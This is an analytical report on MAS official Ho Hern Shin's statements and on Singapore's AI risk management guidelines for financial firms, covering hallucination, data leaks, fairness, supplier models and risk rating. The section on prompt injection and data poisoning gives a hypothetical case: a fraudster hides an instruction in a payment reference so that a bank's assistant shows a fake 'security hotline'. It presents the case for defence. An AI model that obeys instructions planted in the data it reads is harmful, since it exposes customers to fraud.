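# Ho Hern Shin's public statements on generative AI risk in financial institutions

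## Ho Hern Shin's role and public record on AI

Ho Hern Shin is the deputy managing director for financial supervision at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In November 2025, MAS proposed its Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which describe what supervisors will look for when judging how well banks, insurers and other financial institutions manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The guidelines cover generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or other content from patterns learned in training.

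Ho was the official MAS quoted in support of the proposal. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) reprints her two-sentence statement from the MAS press release. The statement merits close reading because of the post she holds and because her description can now be compared with the final guidelines, which MAS issued in October 2026.

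### The post

MAS does several jobs that many countries divide among separate bodies. According to Caproasia's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Makes Key Changes to Senior Management Team* (2021), it runs monetary policy, monitors the economy for emerging vulnerabilities, and supervises financial firms, including banks, insurers, financial advisers and stock exchanges. It also promotes Singapore as a financial centre, which includes helping firms adopt new technology. Having both duties gives MAS a reason to present AI guidelines as a help to business, which is relevant when interpreting Ho's statement. Ho works in supervision, while a different deputy, Leong Sing Chiong, was responsible for markets and development in the 2021 line-up.

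Ho took over financial supervision from Ong Chong Tee on 1 April 2021, Caproasia reported. Until then she had been assistant managing director for banking and insurance. Earlier, she had overseen teams that wrote policy and supervised firms on money laundering, technology risk and cybersecurity, and environmental risk. She had also run human resources for some years.

An undated profile, FF News' *Ms Ho Hern Shin, Deputy Managing Director (Financial Supervision), MAS*, lists three MAS groups under Ho: Banking & Insurance; Capital Markets; and Policy, Payments & Financial Crime. These groups deal with most of the firms that the AI guidelines address, which makes Ho the natural person to speak for the proposal. Technology risk is probably the part of a supervisor's ordinary work closest to AI risk, so she also came to the subject with relevant experience, though the profile does not mention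 AI.

Ho very probably still holds the post, but the evidence is indirect. The latest dated source for her title is the November 2025 release, which calls her "Deputy Managing Director". On 1 October 2026 MAS announced a reshuffle of its senior management, effective 1 November. *Jacqueline Loh to step down as MAS deputy MD* (Tan Nai Lun, 2026) reports that Loo Siew Yee would take over the corporate development post from Loh, and Gillian Tan would take over Loo's work on prudential policy, money laundering, enforcement and payments. That work belongs to one of the three groups listed under Ho, so part of her area has a new head. None of these moves fills or vacates Ho's own post, and the search found no report of her leaving it.

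### What MAS had done on AI before November 2025

The AI guidelines came after seven years of softer measures. In 2018 MAS set out principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for the use of AI in finance. A methodology and toolkit followed between 2020 and 2023, according to *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The principles remain in place, and *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the AI guidelines as a complement to them.

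The FEAT principles predate the public arrival of generative AI, which MAS addressed through Project MindForge, an industry group it started in 2023. The group first produced a white paper with a framework of generative AI risks for banks. (Linklaters dates the paper to May 2024; MAS's managing director has placed it in "early 2024".) A second phase added insurers, capital markets firms, industry associations, and technology and consulting companies. It also covered older kinds of AI and AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal, often by using other software.

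This second phase produced a set of handbooks. An executive handbook came out on the same day as the proposed guidelines. A longer handbook on day-to-day implementation followed in March 2026, with a supplement of case studies from financial institutions, according to *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

In 2024, MAS also examined the use of AI at key banks in a thematic review, which covers one subject across several firms. MAS said the AI guidelines build on that review and on discussions with financial institutions.

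The review shows supervisors what banks do, while the handbooks record what a consortium of firms and their regulator could agree to write down. Both efforts began with banks, but the guidelines apply to every financial institution. The expectations for a small fund manager or a payments company are therefore based on a smaller amount of direct evidence, which comes from the discussions and the later, broader phase of MindForge.

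### The statement of 13 November 2025

Ho said the proposed guidelines give financial institutions "clear supervisory expectations" to support them in using AI in their operations. She also made two claims that need different kinds of support: that the guidelines are "proportionate, risk-based", and that they "enable responsible innovation by financial institutions that implement the relevant safeguards".

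Anyone can judge whether the expectations are clear by reading the draft and asking whether a compliance officer would know what to do next.

"Proportionate" and "risk-based" also describe the text, but both words are imprecise, and Ho did not define them. Elsewhere in the release, MAS tied proportion to the firm (the size and nature of its activities, its use of AI, and its risk profile) and tied the strength of controls to the risk materiality of each use, which is how much that use matters for risk. The two will often agree, but they differ when a large bank uses AI only to search its own manuals, or when a small lender lets a model decide who gets credit. Ho's two-sentence quotation is too short to settle such cases, so the description has to be checked against the guidelines themselves.

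The claim about innovation concerns the guidelines' effects on firms that put the safeguards in place. On a weak reading, Ho meant that a firm with proper controls may innovate, which would be true under almost any guidelines short of a ban. On a stronger reading, Ho meant that firms would do more with AI, and do it more responsibly, than they would have without the guidelines. That would be a real achievement, but nobody could have had evidence for it in November 2025, because the guidelines were still a draft, open for comment to MAS until 31 January 2026.

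Ho's two sentences refer to AI in general and to "key AI-related risks", without naming a specific risk or using the words "generative AI". In the same release, MAS itself included generative AI and AI agents in the scope of the guidelines. Press coverage makes this easy to miss. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) listed several generative AI risks from MAS's consultation paper, such as the leakage of customer data to outside tools, and then immediately paraphrased Ho, so a quick reader could think the list was hers.

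### Chia's account on the same day

Most of the reasoning that Ho's statement leaves out is in a speech by her superior, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun. He gave it at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 13 November 2025, and it was published as *Creating the future of finance* (Chia, 2025). Chia described four areas of AI policy: attracting advanced AI teams to Singapore, helping firms at an earlier stage, governance and safety, and training the workforce. The AI guidelines fall under governance and safety. The other three areas are about getting more AI into finance or preparing people for it, so the speech is at least as much about adoption as about risk.

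Chia's main point on governance was that MAS "did not run ahead of innovation with prescriptive regulation". MAS started MindForge first so that the regulator and the industry would have a common understanding of the risks. The consortium then wrote its risk framework. In July 2025 Chia announced that supervisory guidelines were coming, and the draft appeared in November. Chia said financial institutions had told MAS that they wanted more regulatory clarity.

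That order is defensible, because a regulator that writes detailed rules for a technology it has barely seen in use will probably get them wrong, and firms will then spend money complying with the mistakes. But it also has drawbacks, which Chia did not discuss. Firms under MAS's supervision helped to write the framework that preceded its guidelines, and they have an interest in an account of the risks that is acceptable to them. MAS wrote the guidelines itself and put them out for public comment. The process was also slow. MindForge, the first joint work on generative AI risk, began in 2023, and the final guidelines take effect in October 2027, about four years later.

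Chia also described the mechanism that the stronger reading of Ho's innovation claim requires. Chia said that how quickly firms adopt AI, and how much autonomy they give it, depends partly on how robust their controls are. Singapore's financial firms were already testing agents that handle a credit application from underwriting to approval, or a standard insurance claim from start to finish. A bank that cannot check such a system has good reason to limit what it does, and better controls would let the bank use it for more. This is a plausible argument about what to expect, but Chia offered no figures comparing adoption with and without controls.

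Ho and Chia differed slightly on clarity. Ho called the expectations clear, while Chia called the guidelines "principles-based rather than prescriptive", and principles usually leave a firm to work out the details. Chia's answer was to use two documents. For example, the guidelines would require a firm to assess the risk materiality of its AI uses, and the MindForge handbook would show how other firms do this. MAS and the industry could update the handbook as the technology changed. If the documents work this way in practice, Ho's claim of clarity holds better for both together than for the guidelines alone, which are all that she mentioned.

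Chia was also more direct about the risks than Ho, whose statement mentioned no harms. Chia compared AI to the Mississippi, which carried trade but needed levees, and warned that uncontrolled use of AI could harm consumers and threaten financial stability.

Otherwise the two make much the same points in similar wording. Chia spoke of controls "appropriate to the scale and risk of AI use" and of guardrails "to enable responsible innovation". The overlap suggests a shared institutional message, and it is safest to read Ho's contribution that way. A quotation in a regulator's press release states the regulator's position, and press offices often draft or edit such lines. Ho's quotation is good evidence of what MAS wanted to tell financial institutions in November 2025, but weak evidence of her own views on AI, including whether she would have preferred something stricter.

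The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, republished Chia's speech and added a notice that the views in it are the speaker's own. The notice separates Chia's views from that organisation's and has no bearing on whether Chia was speaking for MAS.

### Other remarks by Ho

A search found no other speeches, panels or interviews in which Ho discusses AI, and no speech by her devoted to generative AI. The closest result was an undated speaker page from the Singapore FinTech Festival, *Ho Hern Shin*, which gives her title, remit and education but no session or remarks. It doesn't show whether she discussed AI at the festival.

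No comment by Ho on the final guidelines turned up. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) cites a MAS statement and quotes no named official. Benicia Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, likewise credits the explanation to MAS as a body, including its report of "strong support" among respondents for a "principles-based and risk-proportionate approach". That wording is close to Ho's language of a year before. At the next FinTech Festival, on 19 November 2026, the managing director again took up the subject. Chia's speech, *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026), was partly about making AI agents safe.

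Ho may have made other public statements about AI. The search did not cover MAS's archive of speeches or the programmes of insurance, financial-crime and cybersecurity events. The head of financial supervision would be most likely to discuss AI there, perhaps briefly in a speech on another subject.

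## Generative AI risks and the safeguards MAS expects

Ho's statement referred to "key AI-related risks" without listing them. MAS had listed such risks in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, a December 2024 information paper on its review of AI at selected banks, and did so again in the consultation paper that contained the draft guidelines. Nothing on record shows which of these risks Ho considers most serious.

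In both papers, MAS argued that generative AI can amplify risks that banks already faced with older AI. A conventional model does one job, such as estimating how many borrowers will repay their loans early, and staff can later compare its estimates with what happened. A generative model can take in and produce almost any text, so nobody can test every possible input, and many outputs have no agreed right answer to check against.

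In a hypothetical example of the risks, a bank in Singapore buys a customer-service assistant from an outside supplier and adds it to its app. The assistant answers questions about fees, cards and home loans, and can look up a logged-in customer's account. The supplier rents the assistant's language model from a large AI developer, with which the bank has no contract.

### False answers

A customer asks her bank's AI assistant what it would cost to repay her home loan two years early. The assistant answers that there is no charge, but the bank actually charges 1.5%, or S$6,000 on the S$400,000 she still owes. By the time she finds out, she has agreed to sell the flat.

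A hallucination is a false output stated as fact. A language model generates text that is likely to follow from the text before it, so a wrong sentence about a fee can be as fluent as a right one. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the customer bears the loss first. The bank then faces complaints and bad publicity, which MAS's 2024 paper describes as a typical result of wrong information from chatbots.

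The main technical remedy MAS found banks exploring was retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the bank's own documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. It can also attach links for checking the answer, though these help only customers who open them. MAS noted that hallucinations are still possible. The model may misread the right passage, or the search may return an outdated document, such as last year's fee schedule.

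Banks in the review also kept a person involved in decisions that used generative AI, and trained staff on the tools' limits. But human reviewers can miss many errors. An employee who has read hundreds of well-written answers and found nearly all of them correct will tend to stop checking, and false answers have the same tone as correct ones. High volume also makes errors harder to catch. If the assistant handles 5,000 questions a day and 1% of its answers are false, 50 customers a day receive a false answer, and an employee who checks a random 200 answers will see about two of them. Review works better when the bank directs it at answers that could cost a customer money and requires the reviewer to open the source document.

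Testing before launch should catch some of these errors. The draft guidelines on testing used the phrase "full range of real-world conditions". In a detailed response dated 30 January 2026, the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) asked MAS to define the phrase more tightly. Its roughly 150 members include banks, asset managers and law firms. The request was reasonable, because the range of conditions has no obvious limit for an assistant that takes free text.

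### Leaks of customer data

Techgoondu reported that MAS's draft named the leakage of customer data to outside generative AI tools as a privacy risk. For example, a customer who has missed a payment might type his identity number, his salary and the illness that kept him off work into such a tool. That text goes to the supplier's servers and perhaps on to the model developer. Either could store it or use it in training, and the customer would have no easy way of finding out.

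MAS's 2024 paper describes several defences. Some banks ran models on private cloud services or their own servers, which kept the data in an environment they controlled. Most had filters that could, for instance, replace personal details with generic placeholders before a request reached the model. Banks also relied on contracts, software that detects sensitive data leaving the bank, and limits on the kinds of data staff could put into generative AI.

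The bank in the example has fewer of these choices because the supplier runs the service, but it can still filter and negotiate. A filter will catch an identity number, which has a fixed format, but it could easily miss a sentence that identifies a man by his job, street and illness. Private hosting would not stop another kind of leak, where the assistant retrieves one customer's record while answering another. The best protection against this leak is ordinary access control, in which software outside the model releases only the records of the person who has logged in.

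### Prompt injection and data poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that causes a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker doesn't have to enter this text in the chat window. For example, a fraudster could send a customer one dollar and use the payment reference to instruct the bank's AI assistant to recommend the fraudster's phone number as a "security hotline". When the customer asks about recent payments, the assistant reads the reference and displays the number in the bank's own app.

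Data poisoning is tampering with the material a model learns from or looks up. An attacker might alter a help page in the bank's document store, or plant false pages on the web for a developer to collect as training data. According to Techgoondu, the draft guidelines listed both kinds of attack as ways to compromise a model's responses. MAS had covered model manipulation in a separate paper on cyber risks in July 2024.

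Banks in the 2024 review tested their models for security weaknesses and filtered inputs. Such tests mainly find attacks the testers thought of. The underlying weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives its instructions and the customer's data as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. It is safer to limit what a hijacked assistant could do, for example by letting it display payments but not make them.

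The draft also mentioned "kill switches" for shutting AI down. ASIFMA asked when MAS would want immediate shutdown and when a narrower measure would be enough, such as limiting the rate of requests or routing them to a fallback. In the example, the narrower measure looks better because the bank could cut the assistant's access to payment records while still letting it answer questions about card fees. Both measures depend on someone noticing the attack first.

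Security has since become a larger concern for MAS. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks of the most advanced AI models, Tan reported.

### Unfair and unexplained answers

MAS was concerned, in the 2024 paper and again in the draft, that opaque training data and the difficulty of measuring bias in generated text could together lead to unfair outcomes. Suppose two customers ask a bank's AI model for help with missed payments, one in English and one in Tamil. The model tells the first about a scheme that would spread her arrears over a year, but politely tells the second only to contact the bank. Nobody designed this difference, which may have arisen because the model learned from far more English text than Tamil. The bank can't confirm that because it has never seen the training data.

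A bank can look for such gaps by asking the same question in several languages, or under different names, and comparing the answers. It first has to decide which differences to test. ASIFMA asked MAS which "protected attributes" firms should test for in Singapore, and how to handle proxies, which are facts, such as an address, that can stand in for a protected attribute. Without an answer, two banks could run different tests and both report that their assistants are fair.

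Suppose the second customer complains and asks why nobody told him about the scheme. The bank can produce the conversation and the documents the assistant retrieved, but it cannot explain why the model left the scheme out. MAS acknowledged in 2024 that established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs were lacking. Asking the model would not reveal the reason, because it will generate a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation had anything to do with the answer.

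The draft's expectations included explainability, disclosure to customers and a channel for redress. ASIFMA wanted firms to be able to rely on monitoring outputs where explanation is not feasible. It called reproducing exact results unrealistic and preferred that firms keep auditable records of their methods. Monitoring would help the bank find a pattern of poor answers in Tamil, but it would do little for the man who has already missed out. An employee with the authority to reopen his case would probably help him more than any technical explanation.

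MAS's draft also mentioned copyright infringement, which is a smaller risk when an assistant answers questions about fees than when a marketing team generates images.

### What the bank cannot see in a supplier's model

The assistant is third-party AI, meaning AI that a financial institution uses but an outside company develops, operates or provides. MAS found that by 2024 most banks were already using generative AI models that others had trained.

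Most of the safeguards above depend on the bank knowing something about the model, but it may know very little. MAS reported that suppliers may be reluctant to disclose their training data or algorithms, which they regard as proprietary, and that disclosure standards were still developing. Banks could also lack details of how thoroughly a developer had tested its model. In the example, the supplier is itself a customer of the model developer, so it may not have this information either.

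MAS's remedy is "compensatory testing", in which the bank runs its own tests to make up for what the supplier does not disclose. The bank would write several hundred questions of the kind its customers ask, have its own experts write good answers, and compare the assistant's answers with theirs, including in conditions where it is likely to fail. This is worth doing even when the supplier is candid, because a model's score on a public benchmark is a poor measure of how well it will answer questions about one bank's loan terms. But the tests show only how the model behaves on the questions asked, so they could easily miss a bias or a planted weakness that appears in rare circumstances.

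ASIFMA also asked what "inadequate" meant in the draft, which called for compensatory testing where a supplier's disclosures are "inadequate", for both commercial products and open-source models. If the standard is full knowledge of the training data, almost every commercial model falls short and the testing is required in nearly every case.

### When the supplier changes the model

A bank's test results describe only the version of the model it tested. If the developer releases a new version and the supplier switches to it, the app might look the same but start giving tax advice that the old version declined to give. The bank's approval would then rest on tests of a model that the app no longer uses.

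Most banks in the 2024 review had arrangements for suppliers to notify them of new versions. MAS noted in a footnote that a supplier may not report changes it considers immaterial. The supplier judges this without knowing how the bank uses the product, and a change that is trivial for a retailer's chatbot may matter a good deal at a bank. Some banks responded by writing a duty to notify into their contracts. A bank can also repeat its test questions on a schedule, whether or not anyone has announced a change, which is probably more dependable. Version records help a bank trace a fault, but it can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still offers one.

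Suppliers can also add AI to a product that had none when the bank bought it. For instance, a call-centre software supplier might add automatic summaries of customers' calls. MAS found banks exploring contract terms that require suppliers to give notice of such additions or get the bank's agreement first, as well as surveys of whether suppliers use AI.

### Dependence on a few developers

MAS's 2024 paper also warned of concentration risk, which arises when many financial institutions, or their suppliers, rely on the same underlying models. If the developer behind the assistant has an outage, other banks' assistants may stop at the same time. A shared flaw could be worse, because the assistants would keep running and give customers across the country the same wrong answer.

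The safeguard is a contingency plan, with a backup system or a manual process ready. In the example, this means keeping enough trained staff to answer the telephone, which conflicts with the bank's aim if it bought the assistant to employ fewer people. A second supplier helps only if its product runs on a different model, so the bank needs to ask the supplier. The plan protects only the bank that has it. A bank cannot see how many of its competitors depend on the same developer, but MAS supervises them all and could find out.

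### Who answers for the supplier's AI

MAS has consistently put responsibility on the financial institution. The draft applied MAS's existing outsourcing expectations to third-party AI, and a firm that hired a supplier remained responsible for the resulting risks, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

ASIFMA objected that this was too broad. It read the draft as covering AI that a firm buys, AI that a supplier uses in its own work, and AI that a supplier later adds to an existing service. On that reading, the guidelines would apply to nearly all suppliers as nearly all of them come to use AI. Most of ASIFMA's members wanted the scope limited to AI that the firm itself procures. They also argued that suppliers should be responsible for what they control, and that firms should not have life cycle duties for AI that runs entirely inside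 a supplier's operations. ASIFMA added that banks already assess suppliers under MAS's outsourcing and technology rules, so a separate test for AI would duplicate work.

The objection is strongest for incidental uses of AI. If the firm that prints the bank's statements uses AI to plan its delivery routes, the bank would seem to gain little from assessing the routing model. The objection is much weaker for the customer-service assistant, which the bank procured and would have to manage even under ASIFMA's narrower scope.

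But one of ASIFMA's proposals could have weakened protection in the example. ASIFMA suggested focusing duties to notify changes on general-purpose AI providers that have a direct contract with the firm. The bank's contract is with the assistant's supplier, not the model developer, so on a literal reading the weekend switch could have gone unreported. In the same letter, ASIFMA also suggested concentrating on AI tools for customers and on high-impact services, which would have covered the switch.

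MAS kept the broad rule in its final guidelines of October 2026. Firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, as reported in CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The word "operate" covers systems that run on the supplier's side. MAS did let firms phase in the guidelines, as ASIFMA had requested. Xinhua also lists proportionate application among the key expectations, which should lighten the burden for cases like the printing firm. A search found no published MAS reply to ASIFMA's individual points, and press reports do not make clear whether MAS eased the detailed controls on suppliers.

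Those reports also do not give MAS's reasons for keeping the bank accountable, but the case is easy to make. The customer who lost S$6,000 has a contract with the bank and has probably never heard of the supplier. The bank chose the product, connected it to customers' accounts and can disconnect it. MAS supervises the bank but may have no authority over a model developer abroad. And if responsibility passed to the supplier, a bank could reduce its duties by buying AI instead of building it.

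The rule has a drawback for small lenders, which have little bargaining power over global AI developers and may fail to get the audit rights or notices they need. Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry* (2025) warned that some institutions may find the requirements difficult and expensive. A small lender can still decline to buy a product, or use it only where a mistake would do little harm. MAS may intend this, but the smallest firms could end up with the least useful AI as a result.

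### What banks were doing in 2024

When MAS carried out its review in mid-2024, few banks would have launched the assistant in the example. Generative AI was at an early stage, and most banks did not let it deal with customers without a person in between. They were trying it on internal work such as coding, summarising documents and answering staff questions from internal records. Banks typically limited how long pilots ran and how many people could use them.

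Some banks brought risk, legal and technology staff together to check projects at key stages. One had written separate development and validation guidelines for different types of task, such as summarising and question answering. The more advanced banks tested at three levels: the model alone, the model on the bank's own tasks, and the complete system. They also built test sets from their own material. MAS gave the example of summarising customer complaints, where a model that does well on public text may do badly because it was not trained on the bank's complaints or product information.

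MAS set out to collect good practices for others to copy, so the paper is better evidence of what well-prepared banks did than of the state of the whole sector. It reports what "most" or "some" banks did without giving numbers, and it doesn't measure how often the controls worked. The caution about customers is also out of date, given the agent tests Chia described in November 2025.

### The handbooks of March 2026

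Firms got two handbooks within a week that offered more detail than the draft guidelines. MAS published the Project MindForge toolkit, developed by a 24-member consortium, on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

The toolkit's main handbook follows the structure of the draft guidelines, with parts on scope and oversight, risk management, the AI life cycle, and the skills and infrastructure a firm needs. Its supplement of case studies covers the methods firms chose and the difficulties they had, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit*. Another firm's account of a difficult launch could be more useful to the bank in the example than more principles.

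The Association of Banks in Singapore, the banks' trade body, published the second handbook on 24 March through its Standing Committee on Data Management, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. It gave banks their own reference alongside the first handbook, which also had to suit insurers and capital markets firms.

Both handbooks came out while MAS was still reviewing responses to its consultation, more than six months before it issued the final guidelines in October. Until MAS updates the toolkit's handbook, firms that rely on the March edition need to check its advice against the final guidelines, particularly on suppliers, where the industry had pressed for changes.

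## How the guidelines match controls to risk

Under the AI guidelines, a firm's board decides how much AI risk to accept, and staff find and list every use of AI. The firm then rates the risk of each use and applies stricter controls to those with higher ratings. Ho called the proposal clear, proportionate and risk-based. The order of the steps is clear enough, but the ratings depend on each firm's judgment, and two careful banks could rate the same system differently.

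### The board and senior management

MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risk with clear accountability. According to Tan, this includes setting management frameworks, policies, procedures and a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk a firm will take on to reach its goals.

A risk appetite statement helps only if staff can tell when they have exceeded it. A board could adopt "We have a low appetite for AI risk" and believe it had done its duty, but an employee couldn't use that statement to decide whether to switch on a new tool. An employee could apply a specific rule such as "No AI system may decline a loan unless an employee has reviewed the application", and an auditor could check that it was followed.

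Directors can oversee AI risk without knowing how a model works, but they need figures, such as how many uses the firm has rated high-risk and how many are overdue for review. They also need one named executive to answer for each important system. Otherwise the lending and technology departments may each assume that the other is monitoring a model's error rate.

### Finding and recording AI

Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft also called on firms to identify their uses of AI and keep an up-to-date inventory of where and how they use it. The final version covers all forms of AI at all financial institutions, and Digital Policy Alert notes that it applies at group level.

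The scope of "all forms of AI" is not entirely clear. It includes a chatbot and excludes a spreadsheet that adds up repayments, but a formula that a statistician fitted in 2009 to ten years of loan records is harder to classify. The formula was derived from data, as an AI model is, yet the bank may call it a scorecard and not think to list it. The definition can matter as much as any rating, because a firm that defines AI narrowly will have a short inventory and few controls.

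Some uses are also hard to find. An employee may paste a report into a free chatbot, or a supplier may add AI to software the firm already owns. Firms will find some of these uses in purchase records and network logs, and more by asking staff, provided staff don't expect to be punished for answering.

An inventory works better when it lists uses rather than products, because the same product can be harmless in one department and risky in another.

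### Rating a meeting tool and a loan system

A hypothetical bank has two AI systems. It bought the first, which uses a large language model to write summaries of recorded internal meetings. The bank's own analysts built the second, a statistical model that weighs 15 facts about each personal loan applicant and recommends approval or refusal. It handles 20,000 applications a year, and a loan officer makes the final decision on each.

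MAS names three dimensions for rating risk materiality: impact, complexity and reliance. In its 2024 paper on AI at banks, MAS had found that banks already used much the same ones. Impact is the harm to the firm, its customers or others if the AI goes wrong. Complexity depends on the type of model and the novelty of the use. Reliance depends on how much the AI does on its own and how much people check it.

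The two systems differ greatly in impact. If the loan system wrongly recommends refusal in 1% of cases and the officers agree, 200 people a year lose a loan they should have had. Some will borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. A bad meeting summary might give the wrong deadline for a report, but someone who attended will probably notice.

The language model is less dangerous than the system that scores applicants, but it is more complex and harder to understand. An analyst can work out how much each of the 15 facts added to an applicant's score. Nobody at the bank can do anything similar for the language model, which has billions of internal values and belongs to another company.

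Reliance is the hardest to judge because a person sees the output of both systems, so they look alike on an organisation chart. It depends on what the person does with the output. If loan officers overturn 15% of recommendations and write down sensible reasons, they are using their own judgement. If they overturn 0.2%, or 40 applications a year, the system may in effect be deciding, or its recommendations may just be very good. The bank could find out which by having officers assess a sample of applications before they see the recommendation.

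Suppose the bank scores each dimension from 1 to 3. The meeting tool gets 1 for impact, 3 for complexity and 1 for reliance. The loan system gets 3, 1 and 2. MAS leaves the method of combining such scores to the firm, and the method changes the answer:

| Method | Meeting tool | Loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores (3–4 low, 5–7 medium, 8–9 high) | 5: medium | 6: medium |
| Use the highest score | 3: high | 3: high |
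| Let impact decide | 1: low | 3: high |

These methods all use the same facts, but only the last separates the two systems. Adding the scores lets the loan model's simplicity offset the harm it can do, although a simple model can wrongly reject applicants too. Using the highest score makes nearly every language model high-risk, and staff who must treat meeting notes like credit decisions will soon stop taking the label seriously. Impact should probably carry the most weight, with complexity and reliance able to raise a rating but not lower it.

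The firm also has a reason to choose a low rating, because a low rating means less work. One remedy is to have someone outside the department that owns the system approve its rating. MAS supervises many banks, so it could also notice if one rated its credit model far lower than the others rated theirs.

European law gives firms less discretion in rating risk. The European Union's AI Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which would largely determine the rating in the loan case. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes MAS's proposal as generally less prescriptive than the Act.

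But a fixed list works poorly when uses change. Suppose the bank's credit committee starts using the meeting tool's summaries as its official minutes. One summary omits a condition that the borrower must pledge a warehouse as security, and staff release the money without the pledge. The software hasn't changed, but its impact score should have risen from 1 to 3 on the day the committee began using the summaries as minutes. A firm that rates each use can catch this if it rates the tool again when the use changes.

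Matching controls to the size of the firm raises a separate problem. A small lender with the same loan model might handle 300 applications a year instead of 20,000. It can justify a lower impact rating if impact means total harm, but the ratings should match if impact means harm to each applicant. Harm to each applicant seems the better measure for controls that protect the applicant, such as a proper review of a refusal, though the lender's size is a good reason to have fewer committees.

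### Controls for each system

The controls follow a system through its life cycle, from the choice of data to testing, launch, monitoring and retirement. If the bank rates the meeting tool low and the loan system high, a reasonable set might look like this:

| Area | Meeting tool | Loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Rules on which meetings staff may record | Checks that past loan records are accurate and resemble today's applicants |
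| Fairness | A quick trial with different accents | Regular comparison of refusals and errors across groups of applicants |
| Explanation | A label stating that AI wrote the summary | Reasons for each refusal that an officer can give the applicant |
| Human oversight | Correction by someone who attended | An officer with the time and authority to overturn the recommendation |
| Testing | A short pilot with a few teams | Tests on past applications, repeated by staff who did not build the model |
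| Monitoring | A simple way to report mistakes | Tracking of defaults and overturned recommendations, with limits that trigger a review |

The loan system is harder to test than it looks in the table. The bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have. A model could therefore do very well on past loans while wrongly refusing hundreds of good applicants. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of borderline applicants whom the model would refuse, though some would default. The default rate alone measures the bank's own losses and shows little about the harm to applicants.

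"Risk-based" describes the guidelines well in this comparison, because the loan system gets much more attention than the meeting tool, provided the bank has rated their risks sensibly. "Clear" is harder to defend, because a compliance officer would know that the loan system needs fairness testing but would still have to decide which groups to compare, how large a gap is acceptable and how often to check.

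### What a firm risks by ignoring them

MAS guidelines are not legally binding, unlike its regulations and notices, which firms can be penalised for breaking. According to MAS's general description of its rules, a firm that departs from guidelines commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for that alone. But how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk.

Some descriptions of the AI guidelines overstate their legal force. Linklaters wrote of controls that firms "must adopt", and Digital Policy Alert lists "requirements" that enter into force. These descriptions are still fairly accurate about how banks will behave, because few banks want to explain to the authority that licenses and inspects them why they have no AI inventory. A poor assessment could bring closer supervision and demands to fix problems.

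Ignoring the guidelines can also lead a firm to break a binding rule. For example, a bank that never checked where its meeting tool sends recordings might breach Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act if customers' details leak.

The guidelines' softer status should let a firm use a different method if it can show MAS that the method controls the risk equally well. Loan applicants benefit less from this arrangement. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused probably can't claim compensation merely because the bank departed from the guidelines, and has to hope that MAS notices the problem.

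### The consultation and the final version

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October. The basic design survived.

The clearest change is to the timetable, for which MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, Linklaters reported. Firms should now meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan. The 2027 date covers oversight and risk management systems, which include most of the work of listing and rating AI. The 2028 date covers life cycle controls and the firm's capability to manage its AI, according to Digital Policy Alert.

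The phasing, which ASIFMA had requested, puts the steps in a sensible order, since a firm can't match controls to ratings it hasn't made. But it also means a bank could rate its loan system high in October 2027 and take another year to finish the controls. Binding rules still apply in the meantime, and a bank can start with its riskiest system.

The response to ASIFMA's objections about definitions was less visible. ASIFMA's letter "strongly" supported MAS's objective of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability. But its questions about terms such as "protected attributes" cast doubt on Ho's use of the word "clear", because even large banks with big compliance departments could not tell from the draft what some of the tests should cover.

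Accounts of the final version mention no new definition of these terms. MAS generally leaves firms to work out how best to meet its expectations given the nature and scale of their AI use. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong defended this approach before the final version came out, saying that principles would help firms apply risk management proportionately as AI evolves. This is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules about particular kinds of model, but a weaker reason to leave fairness tests undefined, because which groups deserve protection doesn't depend much on the technology.

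MAS kept all firms in scope, with no exemption for small firms or simple tools, and relied on proportionality to lighten the burden. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) likewise reports that firms may adopt different approaches in line with their risk profiles. An exemption by size would have left a small lender that uses a loan model outside the guidelines, even though its applicants need protection as much as a large bank's do.

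The guidelines are still likely to burden small firms more than large ones, relative to their size. Linklaters expected the proposal to require major compliance work. Suppose a fund manager with 12 employees spends 30 working days reading the guidelines, writing a policy and listing its few AI tools. That is about 1% of its staff's working time for the year. A bank with 10,000 employees could spend 3,000 days and use little more than 0.1%.

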